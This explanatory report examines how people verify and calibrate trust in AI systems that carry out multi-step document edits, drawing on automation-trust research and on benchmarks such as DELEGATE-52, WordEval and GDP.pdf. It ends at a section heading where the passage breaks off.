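# Verification and trust when people delegate multi-step document work to AI systems

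## What is delegated document work, and what does it mean to trust it?

In delegated document work, a person gives an AI system a goal and a set of files, such as ledgers, reports, contracts or spreadsheets. The system makes a series of changes and returns the result, with little or no checking by the person between steps. The system is usually a large language model, a program that writes text in response to instructions. Often it can also open files and run code, in which case people call it an agent. Delegating saves time only if the person doesn't redo the work, so it matters how often the result is wrong and whether the person would notice.

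The treasurer of a small non-profit might ask an AI system to split her ledger of the year's expenses into separate files by category, convert the amounts from dollars to euros, and merge the files back into one in date order. A few minutes later, she might have a tidy new ledger that is correct except for one amount. A reimbursement of $412.50 should be €379.50 at the rate she gave, 0.92 euros to the dollar, but the new ledger lists it as €397.50.

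The ledger is real, but the two swapped digits are invented. The ledger belongs to a non-profit called Hack Club and is one of the documents in DELEGATE-52, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) for AI systems doing this kind of work. Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) built the benchmark and describe it in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*. Its tasks include both the split by category and the conversion to euros, and its makers imagined a board treasurer as one of the people who might ask for them.

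### Many steps, one look at the end

If the treasurer had asked a chatbot to convert $412.50 to euros, she would have seen one number on the screen, and a wrong number would have had no effect until she copied it somewhere. When she delegates the whole ledger, she loses the chance to check each result before it is used. The system reads every entry, decides its category, writes it to a file for that category, converts the amount and merges the files back into one ledger. The split can drop an entry, the conversion can garble an amount, and the merge can copy the same expense twice. The treasurer sees none of this happen, because the category files exist only in the middle of the job and the merged ledger replaces them. If the split drops an entry, the merged ledger has no gap to show where it was.

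The problem is, if anything, sharper in spreadsheets. A programmer who delegates can inspect the code and the running application separately. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* that the system's decisions go straight into the user's own cells, which display values but hide the formulas behind them. They argue that reviewing a finished file leaves all oversight to a single inspection, and that a mistake that was obvious at the step where it arose can be hidden in the total. They built a tool that pauses after each step, so they have a stake in the argument. Whether a mistake is easier to spot at an earlier step also depends on the mistake. An amount of €397.50 would have looked as plausible in a file of travel expenses as it does in the merged ledger.

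Some systems show a trace, a record of the plans, actions, sources and screenshots behind the result. The treasurer can read the trace to see steps that were otherwise hidden from her, but she may not have the time. Laban and colleagues note that people who delegate may also lack the expertise to review what they get. Comparing four hundred ledger entries with the originals is dull but not hard. Checking a contract under a foreign country's law takes legal knowledge, and the person may have delegated the work because they lacked it.

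She still has to answer for the result. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind, insist that delegation is more than cutting a job into pieces, because it also assigns authority and responsibility. They list features of a task that bear on how freely anyone should delegate it, and three of them matter a great deal for documents:

- criticality, or how bad the consequences of failure are;
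- verifiability, or how hard and expensive it is to check the outcome;
- reversibility, or how far anyone can undo the effects.

The ledger is highly verifiable because each amount has one correct value. It is also reversible until the old file is lost or someone acts on the new one, for example when the treasurer pays out €397.50 or sends the accounts to her board.

### Errors that give no sign

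A silent error is an error in the result that triggers no warning, failed test or visible oddity. The €397.50 is an example, since it looks like any other amount. Double-entry bookkeeping records every transaction twice, as money leaving one account and arriving in another, so the books still balance if the system wrote €397.50 in both places. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes silent defects in programming, where faulty code passes the automatic checks, from visible failures, where it makes them fail.

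Verification is any act that could show whether the work is right, such as comparing it with the source, recalculating or testing. Scrolling through the ledger to see that it looks neat does not verify the amounts, because it would look neat even if they were wrong. Multiplying the old total by 0.92 and comparing the result with the new total would reveal the error, because the two would differ by €18. Whether an error is silent therefore depends partly on which checks are running. If the treasurer's accounting software compared the totals automatically, the same two digits would trigger a warning.

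Errors also vary in severity, which is how much harm or repair work they cause if nobody finds them. Errors of the same size can differ in severity. An €18 overpayment to a volunteer is a nuisance, while the same €18 in a claim to a funder could mean correcting and resubmitting the whole claim.

### Older worries about automatic machines

People were supervising machines that mostly work long before language models existed, and much of the vocabulary comes from factories and cockpits. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is mainly about process plants, where a computer ran the plant and a human operator stood by for trouble. Bainbridge observed that a company installs automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. If the computer takes in more variables than a person can, and faster, the operator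 can't follow its decisions and can only judge whether they look acceptable. She also noted that automatic control can "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. She advised designers that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which the treasurer's ledger does not.

In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named three problems with how people use automation. Misuse is relying on automation too much, which can lead people to fail to monitor it properly. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, and they name false alarms as a common cause. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a job without due regard for the effect on human performance.

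*Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes real cases of misuse and disuse. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew failed to intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in paper mills rejected automatic controllers and so undermined their benefit. Lee and See wanted to explain why people rely on machines too much in some cases and too little in others, and they concluded that trust plays a large part.

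### Trust is an attitude, reliance is an act

Trust, for the treasurer, is her expectation that the system will do the task without harmful error. Reliance is her act of accepting the ledger and using it. Lee and See distinguish the two by treating trust as part of a sequence that can lead to reliance. Beliefs about the system shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes an act if circumstances allow, which they often don't. A treasurer with a board meeting in an hour may use a ledger she has doubts about. Another may trust the system completely but do the job by hand because explaining the task would take longer. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, therefore want researchers to study reliance through what people accept and reject, separately from the trust they report.

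Whether an act of reliance was a good one depends on the output:

| | The treasurer accepts the ledger | The treasurer rejects the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| The ledger is right | Appropriate reliance: she saves the time | Under-reliance: she redoes correct work |
| The ledger is wrong | Overreliance: the error reaches the board | Appropriate rejection: she corrects the error or starts again |

Overreliance, then, is the act of accepting wrong output, whatever the person feels. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) adds that it is typically unintentional. The treasurer, for example, accepts a wrong amount without meaning to when she accepts the ledger that contains it.

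Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate system will land in the top left corner of the table nearly every time, and her record will look excellent. Raees and Papangelis do not call this appropriate reliance, because she is merely complying and would have accepted the wrong ledgers too. They use a stricter definition, in which appropriate reliance means telling right output from wrong and acting on the difference.

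The table is also simpler than real document work. The treasurer can keep the ledger and fix one line, and Lee and See concede that reliance is often a matter of degree. Some researchers use the word "delegation" in a narrower, all-or-nothing sense. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses it for letting the AI's output stand without revision.

### Calibrated for which task?

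Trust is calibrated when it matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds what the system can do, and distrust as trust that falls short of it. They add that trust can be more or less specific, which may be the most useful part of their account for delegated work.

Suppose the treasurer's system puts 999 entries in 1,000 in the right date order but assigns only 900 in 1,000 to the right category. If she judges it by its average accuracy, about 95%, she trusts it too little with sorting and too much with categories. Lee and See call the remedy functional specificity, which means basing her trust on the particular function she is using. Her trust should also change with time and circumstance (temporal specificity), because a ledger ten times as long or a new version of the model can change how reliably the system does the same task.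 Laban and colleagues give users a similar warning about fields of work, since good results with Python code are no reason to expect good results with an earnings statement.

Tomašev and colleagues extend calibration to the person delegating, who also needs a fair idea of her own abilities. If the treasurer mistypes one amount in fifty when she converts a ledger by hand, a system that gets one in a thousand wrong is an improvement, and refusing to use it would also be a mistake.

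### From error rate to undetected error rate

The damage that reaches the board depends on the system and the reviewer together. The miss rate is the share of real errors that a reviewer fails to find, and the false alarm rate is the share of correct items that the reviewer marks as wrong. The undetected error rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass review. An output has to be wrong, and then the reviewer has to miss it, so:

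undetected error rate = error rate × miss rate

If 1,000 ledgers each contain at most one error and the error rate is 5%, 50 of them are wrong. A reviewer with a miss rate of 40% catches 30 of these and lets 20 through, so the undetected error rate is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. If she also has a false alarm rate of 10%, she rejects 95 of the 950 correct ledgers. Fewer than one in four of her rejections (30 of 125) are then justified, and she might start to wonder whether checking is worth the trouble.

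Because the error rate and the miss rate are multiplied, less careful checking can cancel out the gains from a better model. If a better model halves the error rate to 2.5%, but the treasurer is impressed and checks less carefully, doubling her miss rate to 80%, 20 wrong ledgers in 1,000 still get through. The miss rate also varies by type of error. A reviewer who is quick to spot a missing page may be very bad at spotting swapped digits, so the miss rate in the formula has to be the rate for the errors the system actually makes. The formula also doesn't include severity, so 20 undetected errors could be rounding slips or payments to the wrong person.

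### Why rare errors are a different problem

Frequent errors do damage, but people who notice them learn to check the work. Suppose the treasurer delegates one ledger a month and notices every error, and each ledger has the same chance of being wrong. If one ledger in five is wrong, her chance of getting through a year without an error is about 7%, so she will almost certainly learn that she has to check. The chance of an error-free year is 78% if one ledger in fifty is wrong, and 98% if one in five hundred is. After an error-free year, she can therefore conclude that the system is not terrible, but she can hardly tell whether it gets one ledger in fifty wrong or one in five hundred, which is a tenfold difference in risk.

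Silent errors make this worse, because she learns only from the errors she finds. If she misses 40% of errors and the system gets one ledger in fifty wrong, she will find a mistake about once in 83 ledgers, or once in seven years. If she misses every error, the system will seem flawless to her, whatever its error rate.

Bainbridge wrote that control-room operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time. The knowledge they would need in a failure develops only through use and feedback, which a system that seldom fails can't provide. She thought it would be a mistake to make the computer fail more often to keep operators alert, because they would then stop trusting it. She suggested practice on simulators instead, and remarked that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training.

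## How often do AI systems damage documents over many steps?

The error rates in the treasurer's examples so far are made up. Real ones are hard to get because somebody has to let an AI system edit a document many times and then work out what went wrong, and most edits have no correct version to compare the result with. DELEGATE-52, which Laban and colleagues released in April 2026, avoids this problem by using only edits that a second instruction can reverse. If a system splits the treasurer's ledger by category and then merges the files again, the result should match the original ledger, and any difference counts as damage.

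### How DELEGATE-52 works

The benchmark contains 310 documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and weaving patterns, with about six documents per field. All are real documents from the internet, between 2,000 and 5,000 tokens long. (A token is a fragment of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word.) Each document comes with roughly five to ten pairs of instructions and a set of distractors, which are related files that the system doesn't need for the job. The distractors for the Hack Club ledger include a chart of accounts and the organisation's reimbursement policy.

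One round trip with the ledger goes like this:

1. The model receives the ledger, the distractors and a forward instruction, which is to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. It returns the new files.
2. In a fresh session, with no memory of the first, the model receives those files and the inverse instruction, which is to merge them into one ledger in date order.
3. A program compares the ledger that comes back with the original and gives it a score.

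The next round trip uses a different pair of instructions and starts from the damaged ledger that came back. Ten round trips make a chain of 20 interactions, and nobody looks at the files in between. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones in a new order.

The reconstruction score after *k* interactions is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝ<sub>k/2</sub>)

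where s is the original document, ŝ<sub>k/2</sub> is the version that exists after k/2 round trips, and sim is a similarity between 0 and 1 (the results below are percentages). RS@20 therefore compares the ledger after ten round trips with the ledger at the very start.

The difficult part is computing sim. For each field, Laban and colleagues wrote a parser that turns the text into a structured list of its contents, and a rule for comparing two such lists. A recipe becomes ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 800 lowers the score, but writing 200 grams as 0.2 kilograms or reordering the ingredients does not. To check each rule, they deleted parts of documents and required the score to fall at least in proportion to the amount deleted.

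They also tried cheaper substitutes for the parsers, such as asking GPT 5.4 to rate how similar two versions were. On the harder cases, where the two versions were about the same length, its ratings accounted for less than a quarter of the variation in the parser scores. Models used this way tended to give overly high ratings to documents that looked right but contained important errors.

The score measures how similar the content is, with weights that the researchers chose for each field, so one wrong digit can lower the score more than a reordered page. A score of 75% therefore does not mean that a quarter of the words are wrong, though the paper's summary, that the best models "corrupt an average of 25% of document content", is easy to misread that way.

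### Results after 20 interactions

Laban and colleagues ran 19 models through the chain. All lost content, and the average loss by the end was about 50 points. The table shows the three best models and three others for comparison.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
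| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 score almost the same after one round trip but are nearly 16 points apart after ten. A short trial would not have shown which model was safer for a long job.

There are also large differences between fields that the averages don't show. The researchers call a model "ready" for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. Seventeen of the 19 models were ready for Python programming. No other field had a majority of ready models, and even Gemini 3.1 Pro was ready in only 11 of the 52 fields. About four in five combinations of model and field ended with a loss of 20 points or more.

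Single round trips with GPT 5.2 give some idea of why. It did better on documents that are repetitive and full of numbers and punctuation, and worse on ordinary prose. It averaged 97.3% on science and engineering files and 89.9% on everyday documents. Structured records, which include accounting files, averaged 91.5%, lower than one might expect given how regular ledgers are. Laban and colleagues connect the pattern to earlier findings that models are strongest in fields where a program can check the answer, such as coding, because developers can then reward correct answers in training.

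Even "ready" is a loose standard for accounts. A ledger of 400 equally weighted entries can score 98% with eight of them completely wrong. The treasurer's €397.50 would lower the score by at most a quarter of a percentage point.

### Longer files, spare files and tools

The main experiment used short documents. To test the effect of length, Laban and colleagues cut one long document from each of five fields down to several sizes and gave the versions to GPT 5.4. After 20 interactions, the 1,000-token versions scored 91.4% and the 10,000-token versions 59.9%. Each extra 1,000 tokens lowered the score by about 0.7 points after the first round trip and 3.6 points after the tenth, so a test with few interactions underestimates the effect of length. With only five documents at each size, the individual figures are noisy (the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the 4,000-token ones at first),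 but overall, scores fell steeply as length increased. Ten thousand tokens is about 7,500 words, and many contracts are longer.

Distractors have a similar delayed effect. Removing them raised GPT 5.4's score by only 0.4 points after the first round trip, but by 6.3 points after the tenth. A treasurer who uploads the whole finance folder because it is easier than picking out the ledger may get more errors in later steps, though she is unlikely to notice a problem in the first result.

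Four GPT models all did worse when given a basic harness (the software that lets a model act on files), with commands to read, write and delete files and to run Python. Their scores after 20 interactions were an average of 6 points lower than without tools. GPT 5.4 finished at 68.3% with the harness and 71.5% without it. This is unexpected, because a model with tools can write a short program that changes only what needs changing, whereas a model without them has to write out the whole file again for every edit and could make a mistake in any line.

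This is partly because the models seldom edited by running code, which would have helped. GPT 4.1 made only 10% of its edits that way, and GPT 5.4 made 45%. Otherwise they mostly wrote the files out directly, as they had without tools, and they also had to read two to five times as much text. The tasks are also hard to do with short programs, since deciding whether a pizza receipt belongs under events or under staff costs takes judgement. For three of the four models, including GPT 5.4, most or all of the final gap between working with and without tools was already there after the first round trip, so the tools did not make the damage build up much faster after that.

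The kind of edit also matters, but only slightly. In nearly 15,000 single round trips with GPT 5.2, edits that involved splitting and merging or classification scored lower, and local changes to pieces of text scored higher. The correlations are all below 0.1, so the kind of edit predicts very little about any one job. The number of operations is perhaps a better predictor. Edits with a single operation averaged 94.0%, while those that combined five averaged 82.6%. The treasurer's request involves sorting, classifying, converting and merging, which puts it towards the harder end.

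### A few large failures

In individual runs, most of the damage comes from sudden large drops in the score, which averaging over hundreds of runs smooths into a gradual decline. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip in which the score falls by at least 10 points, and they attribute about 80% of all degradation to such failures. The share is higher in their breakdown by model, ranging from 81% for GPT 5.4 to 97% for GPT 5 Nano. Between these failures, a model often returns the document almost perfectly.

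For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 38.1% of runs had at least one critical failure in 20 interactions. Critical failures lowered scores by an average of 19.2 points across all runs, or about 50 points across only the runs that had one. All the smaller drops together lowered scores by about 3 points per run. So the treasurer would probably get a ledger that is close to intact, with a bit more than a one-in-three chance of getting one that has lost around half its score.

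How does the risk build up over the chain? Gemini 3.1 Pro had a critical failure in the first round trip in 6.5% of runs. If every round trip carried the same risk, independently of the others, the share of runs with at least one critical failure after ten round trips would be

1 − (1 − 0.065)<sup>10</sup> ≈ 49%.

The actual share was 38.1%, so the risk must have fallen at some point. The table below shows when this happened, based on the paper's cumulative shares. It gives the risk of a critical failure per round trip among runs that have not yet had one.

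| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude 4.6 Opus | GPT 5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk in round trip 1 | 6.5% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Average risk, round trips 2–6 | 6.2% | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| Average risk, round trips 7–10 | 2.3% | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Share with a failure by interaction 20, if the first risk had stayed constant | 49% | 77% | 78% |
| Actual share | 38% | 50% | 55% |

For Gemini, a constant risk fits very well up to interaction 12, where the predicted share is 33% and the actual share is 32%. Nearly all of the gap between the predicted and actual shares opens after that, when the risk drops to about a third of its earlier level. For the other two models, the risk drops at the same point and also earlier, after the first round trip.

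Repetition is the most likely cause of the late drop in risk. The benchmark has 2,125 edits for 310 documents, or about seven per document, so a typical document runs out of new edits at about the point where the risk falls. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of repetition directly. GPT 5.4 finished at 87.1% when it went through the same pair of instructions ten times and at 66.9% when it cycled through different pairs on the same documents, although the two conditions were within a point of each other after the first round trip. The researchers conclude that variety causes most of the damage, and they suspect that their main results would have been worse with ten different edits for every document.

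Differences between documents probably account for the earlier drop. If some documents are fragile and others are easy, the fragile ones fail first, leaving the easy ones. That would make the risk fall from the beginning, as it does for Claude and GPT but hardly at all for Gemini. It may also partly explain why repeating the edits does so little damage. In a run that reaches its eighth round trip without a critical failure, the model has already handled each of these edits on this document, so repeating them should add little risk. Early damage might also leave less to damage later, since a date that is already missing from an entry can't be lost again. The published figures don't separate these possibilities.

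In a longer experiment, GPT 5.4's score fell from 72.9% after 20 interactions to 58.7% after 100, and the model was still losing content on edits it had done many times before.

The early figures are the better guide for most delegated work, because people who hand over a document usually want something new done to it. A 6.5% risk per round trip is about 3% per instruction, if the forward and inverse edits are equally risky. Whether the damage accumulates depends on which version of the ledger the treasurer uses for each new request. If she uses the last output, as the benchmark does, an entry lost in one step will be missing from the later ones. If she goes back to her original ledger every time, each request still has its own risk, but an error in one can't pass into the next.

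### Missing content and wrong content

Laban and colleagues tried to separate deletion from corruption, meaning content that is present but wrong, by counting the elements in each document, such as ledger entries, before and after. If 100 entries go in, 90 come back and the score is 70%, then 10 points of the 30-point loss count as deletion and the other 20 as corruption. A treasurer will probably suspect a problem if a ledger comes back half as long, but may not if it has the right number of entries and the wrong amounts.

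By this count, deletion made up 70–73% of the damage for two of the weakest models, GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, but only 22–27% for Claude 4.6 Opus and Sonnet. As models improve, they do less damage, but a larger share of it takes careful reading to find.

The contrast may be less sharp than it appears from these numbers. A model that drops one entry and invents another still gets full marks for coverage because the count is unchanged, so the whole loss counts as corruption. When the researchers also labelled individual failures by type, the share of deletions ranged only from 28% for Claude 4.6 Opus to 43% for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Chat, and corruption was the larger part for every model.

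The researchers describe the errors as silent, but nobody read the documents, so the experiment didn't measure how many errors a person would have missed. Some would have been obvious, such as files that stop halfway or files with broken syntax, which accounting software might refuse to open. The benchmark defines critical failures as large errors, which people would not always miss.

### What the benchmark leaves out

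With the round trip, the researchers don't have to write a correct answer for each edit, but they also never check the edit the user asked for. Suppose the model puts a flight to a conference in the file for office supplies. When it merges the files in date order, the flight goes back to its proper place, and the score is 100%. But the treasurer wanted the category files, and two of their totals are wrong. Laban and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the score measures how well content survives editing, rather than the quality of any one edit.

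A model could get a perfect score by doing nothing, since an unchanged document is a perfect reconstruction. To check for this, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 editing steps by whether the model had attempted the task. It judged 94% to be full or partial attempts, so models rarely skipped the task entirely. But about one step in six was only a partial attempt, and because a partial edit is easier to reverse than a complete one, these attempts probably inflate the scores.

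Other features of the design make the models look worse than they might in an office. Half of the instructions undo the previous one, which few users would ask for. Some instructions also require extra bookkeeping to make the edits reversible, such as a separate file that records the original order of the sections. If the model garbles that file, it loses points for something a real user may not have cared about. There is also no human baseline, so nobody knows how much of a ledger a bookkeeper would preserve over the same 20 steps.

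After the paper attracted considerable attention, its publisher, Microsoft, added qualifications in *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*. The follow-up describes DELEGATE-52 as a stress test and diagnostic tool that does not measure task completion or user satisfaction. It puts the loss for strong models at roughly 19–34% over 20 interactions, and below 1% for Python. It adds that the test used a simple harness and gave people little chance to intervene, whereas commercial products can add verification loops and tools for specific file types.

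These are fair points, and the paper had already made several of them. The claim about commercial products is harder to assess, because Microsoft sells AI systems for office work and the note gives no figures for how much of the damage those extra checks prevent. The poor results with basic tools don't show how commercial products would perform, since a harness built for spreadsheets might do much better than one that gives a model only an empty Python environment. The size of the improvement will remain unknown until someone runs the same chain through a commercial product.

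### Newer systems

Nobody seems to have published a rerun of DELEGATE-52 on models from the second half of 2026. The newest GPT model in the experiment dates from March. GPT models improved from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between GPT 4o and GPT 5.4, so current models would very likely score higher, but assuming the trend will continue to 100% would be rash.

The closest recent evidence comes from *WordEval* (Park, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight agents on Microsoft Word documents, with 546 single edits and 96 tasks that combine several edits in one document. The agents ran in full commercial or open-source harnesses and could choose their own tools. Unlike DELEGATE-52, the test both compares the edited file with a correct version and checks that specified parts of the surrounding document are unchanged.

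All eight agents did worse on the combined tasks. The best, Anthropic's Claude Code with the model Opus 5, fell from 87.5% to 84.4%. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 fell from 67.6% to 61.5%, and the weakest agent fell from 47.3% to 29.2%. Three people who did the same tasks by hand dropped further than most of the agents, from 85.2% to 69.4%.

If errors were independent, an agent that gets 87.5% of single edits right would get two in a row right only 77% of the time, and three in a row 67%. Claude Code did better than that. The comparison is rough, because the combined tasks use a different mix of Word commands, but it suggests that an agent's failures cluster in certain operations. For example, an agent that can't handle a certain type of chart would fail every task that includes one but might do fine on the rest. Park and colleagues tested only a few edits at a time on short synthetic documents,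 so their results don't establish how accurate agents are after twenty edits.

They give a good example of an error that is hard to see. When asked for a bulleted list, an agent can type a bullet character in front of each line instead of creating a real Word list. The page looks almost the same, but Word doesn't recognise the lines as a list, which causes problems when someone later tries to change the list's level or formatting.

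People also make mistakes in this kind of work. *WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested formatting changes on real Word files. Even when every change was spelled out, the best agent got all of them right in only 62.9% of tasks. Human annotators did so in 50.0%, though they got slightly more of the individual changes right than the agent did (85% against 82%).

### When the mistake is in the reading

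All of these tests start from a clear instruction about what to change. In much professional work, the system first has to work out what a long document means, and a mistake at that stage can make every later edit wrong, even if each is carried out correctly. If an agent takes last year's exchange rate from an old policy and applies it correctly to 400 entries, a round trip with the same rate will restore the original ledger exactly and won't reveal the error.

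*GDP.pdf* (Garre, Ritchie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from the data company Surge AI, examines this kind of error with 100 questions about real PDF files. People in ten professions wrote the questions from their own work. A model passes a question only if its answer meets every item on an expert's checklist. In July 2026 the best of 17 models, GPT-5.6 Sol, passed 30.7% of the time.

In many of the failures, the model quoted text that was in the file. Models cited sections of a property deed that a later amendment had replaced. When asked whether a car insurance policy covered a collision with someone who lived full-time in a motorhome, they relied on the clause that grants cover and missed the exclusions that remove it. Another task was to list the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, and most models ignored a footnote that changes the date for one company and so removes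 it from the list. These errors are more convincing than an invented quotation because a user who looked up the quoted passage would find it.

Such mistakes can also cause further errors within a single answer. On a construction plan, models had to use a table to identify the most common window type and then count those windows on the drawing. Some picked the wrong row or column of the table and so got the count wrong.

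Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models had made a serious mistake on it, so the 30.7% pass rate leaves out the easy questions and does not estimate how often AI systems read documents correctly. They also warn against treating it as a measure of professional work in general. The study is more useful as a catalogue of what goes wrong. The models had no tools, and another model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, marked their answers.

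The scores have risen quickly since then. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page, a running leaderboard for several of its benchmarks, now lists Gemini 4 Carbon's 56.4% as the best result on GDP.pdf. It's unclear from the page whether the settings are the same as in July, but a gain of nearly 26 points is too large to dismiss. The best score on a companion test with spreadsheets is 43.1%.

Longer jobs remain much harder. The same leaderboard includes 50 tax assignments in which agents must work through a client's records, notice problems the client may have overlooked, and produce the finished work. An attempt passes if it meets 95% of the marking criteria. The best model, Claude Fable 5.2, passes 15.6% of the time. Incomplete returns and returns with a wrong figure both count as failures, so we can't calculate a rate of silent errors from this result, but it suggests that the clients in Surge AI's assignments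 would still need someone to check the work.

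## How are error rates and error severity measured?

DELEGATE-52, WordEval and GDP.pdf give very different impressions of how often AI systems make errors, partly because DELEGATE-52 counts surviving content, WordEval counts correct edits, and GDP.pdf counts fully correct answers. Readers need to know what an error rate is a share of to interpret it. Severity needs a separate measure because an error rate doesn't include it.

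### One wrong amount, five error rates

Suppose the treasurer's ledger has 400 entries with five cells each. This time she asks the system to split the ledger by category, convert the amounts, merge the files, write a one-page summary for the board and fill in a claim to a funder. During the conversion, the system writes €397.50 instead of €379.50 for one reimbursement, and it makes no other mistake. The total in the board summary is therefore €18 too high. The claim is correct because the funder doesn't cover that reimbursement.

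| Unit | Wrong | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell in the ledger | 1 | 2,000 | 0.05% |
| Entry in the ledger | 1 | 400 | 0.25% |
| Step | 1 | 5 | 20% |
| Document | 2 | 3 | 67% |
| Whole workflow | 1 | 1 | 100% |

All five rates are correct. The vendor could advertise 99.95% accuracy, and the treasurer could complain that the job failed.

The error rate per step depends the most on how errors and steps are counted. The system added up the board summary correctly but used a wrong amount from an earlier step. Counting that inherited error would mean that two of the five steps went wrong, rather than one. A log of the same job might list forty small actions instead of five steps, which would lower the rate to 2.5% if only the original error were counted.

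To get from a rate per cell to a rate per document, one has to know how the errors cluster. If every cell had a 0.05% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the share of ledgers without any error would be

(1 − 0.0005)<sup>2,000</sup> ≈ 37%.

If the same number of errors all fell in one ledger out of ten, 90% of ledgers would be error-free. Most of the damage in DELEGATE-52 came from a few large failures, so assuming that errors are independent probably overestimates the share of documents that contain errors.

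An error rate and a miss rate also have to use the same unit, either errors or ledgers, when they are multiplied. The earlier calculation of the undetected error rate assumed at most one error per ledger. If a ledger contains three errors and the treasurer has a 40% chance of missing each one, the chance that she misses at least one is 1 − 0.6<sup>3</sup>, or 78%. Applying the 40% rate to the whole ledger would understate that chance by about half.

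The document is usually the most useful unit of measurement for deciding whether to accept a file, because the reviewer accepts or rejects the whole file. The number of wrong cells is more useful for estimating how long the repair will take.

### Right once or right every time

AI models can answer the same request differently each time, mainly because they choose their words partly at random. Developers can turn off much of this randomness. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents still succeeded on some runs of a task and failed on others, even with this randomness turned off wherever the model allowed it.

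A treasurer who delegates a ledger every month therefore needs to know more than the success rate on one try. If *p* is that success rate and the tries are independent, then:

- the chance that at least one of *k* tries succeeds, which researchers write as pass@k, is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>k</sup>;
- the chance that all *k* tries succeed, written pass^k, is *p*<sup>k</sup>.

With a success rate of 90% and four tries, pass@4 is 99.99% and pass^4 is 66%.

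A high pass@k is useful when something can identify the correct attempt, as automatic tests often can for a computer program. It helps the treasurer much less, because if she asks for the ledger four times and gets four slightly different versions, she still has to find out which one is right.

In practice nobody knows *p*, so researchers estimate these chances from a limited number of runs. If a model succeeds in *c* out of *n* runs, the usual estimates are

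pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Suppose a model gets a task right in five runs out of six. Its success rate on one try is 83%. Pass@4 is 100%, because any four of those six runs include a correct one. Pass^4 is 5/15, or 33%.

Two systems with the same average success rate can differ in how consistently they handle each task. One system with a 90% success rate might handle nine kinds of ledger perfectly and always fail on the tenth, while another fails one time in ten on every kind. The first has a pass^4 of 90% and the second 66%. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference with a consistency score, the average over all tasks of (2*p* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. The first system scores 1 and the second 0.64. A system that fails every time also scores 1, so the score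 is only useful alongside the success rate. The treasurer would find the first system easier to use, because she could learn which ledgers to do by hand.

Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in two benchmarks, one with general research questions and one with simulated customer service. All the models had modest consistency, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A combined reliability score, which also covers sensitivity to rewording and how well a model's stated confidence matches its results, rose only slightly across models released over 24 months, while accuracy climbed. The newest models tested date from spring 2026, and neither benchmark involves editing long documents.

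More recent models do very well on one try and noticeably worse when they have to be right every time. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with one original and three close variants. A model tries each question four times and passes a family only if all 16 answers are correct.

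The five best of 18 models answered 96–98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 86% of question families on average. Most of the drop comes from changing the question, since the same models answered an unchanged question correctly four times in a row in 94–98% of cases.

If each answer independently had a 97% chance of being right, a model would get all 16 right only 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because failures are concentrated in particular questions. In one family of questions about spatial positions, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, while very few answers to the other three were wrong. A trial on last year's ledger may therefore be a less reliable guide to this year's than the treasurer hopes if someone has changed the layout.

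The strict measure also widens the gaps between models. Claude Opus 5.5 trailed GPT-6.2 Astra by 6.6 points on a single try and by 29.4 points on whole families.

These figures probably overstate how often models fail at easy tasks, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in their test panel had got wrong. Nearly three quarters of the wrong answers were mistakes in reading images. On text-only question families, the nine best models passed 83–97%, so the results apply more to scanned receipts than to typed ledgers. All the questions were single requests, without tools or later steps. In 40% of the failed cases, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which resembles the treasurer's problem.

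### Who decides how bad an error is?

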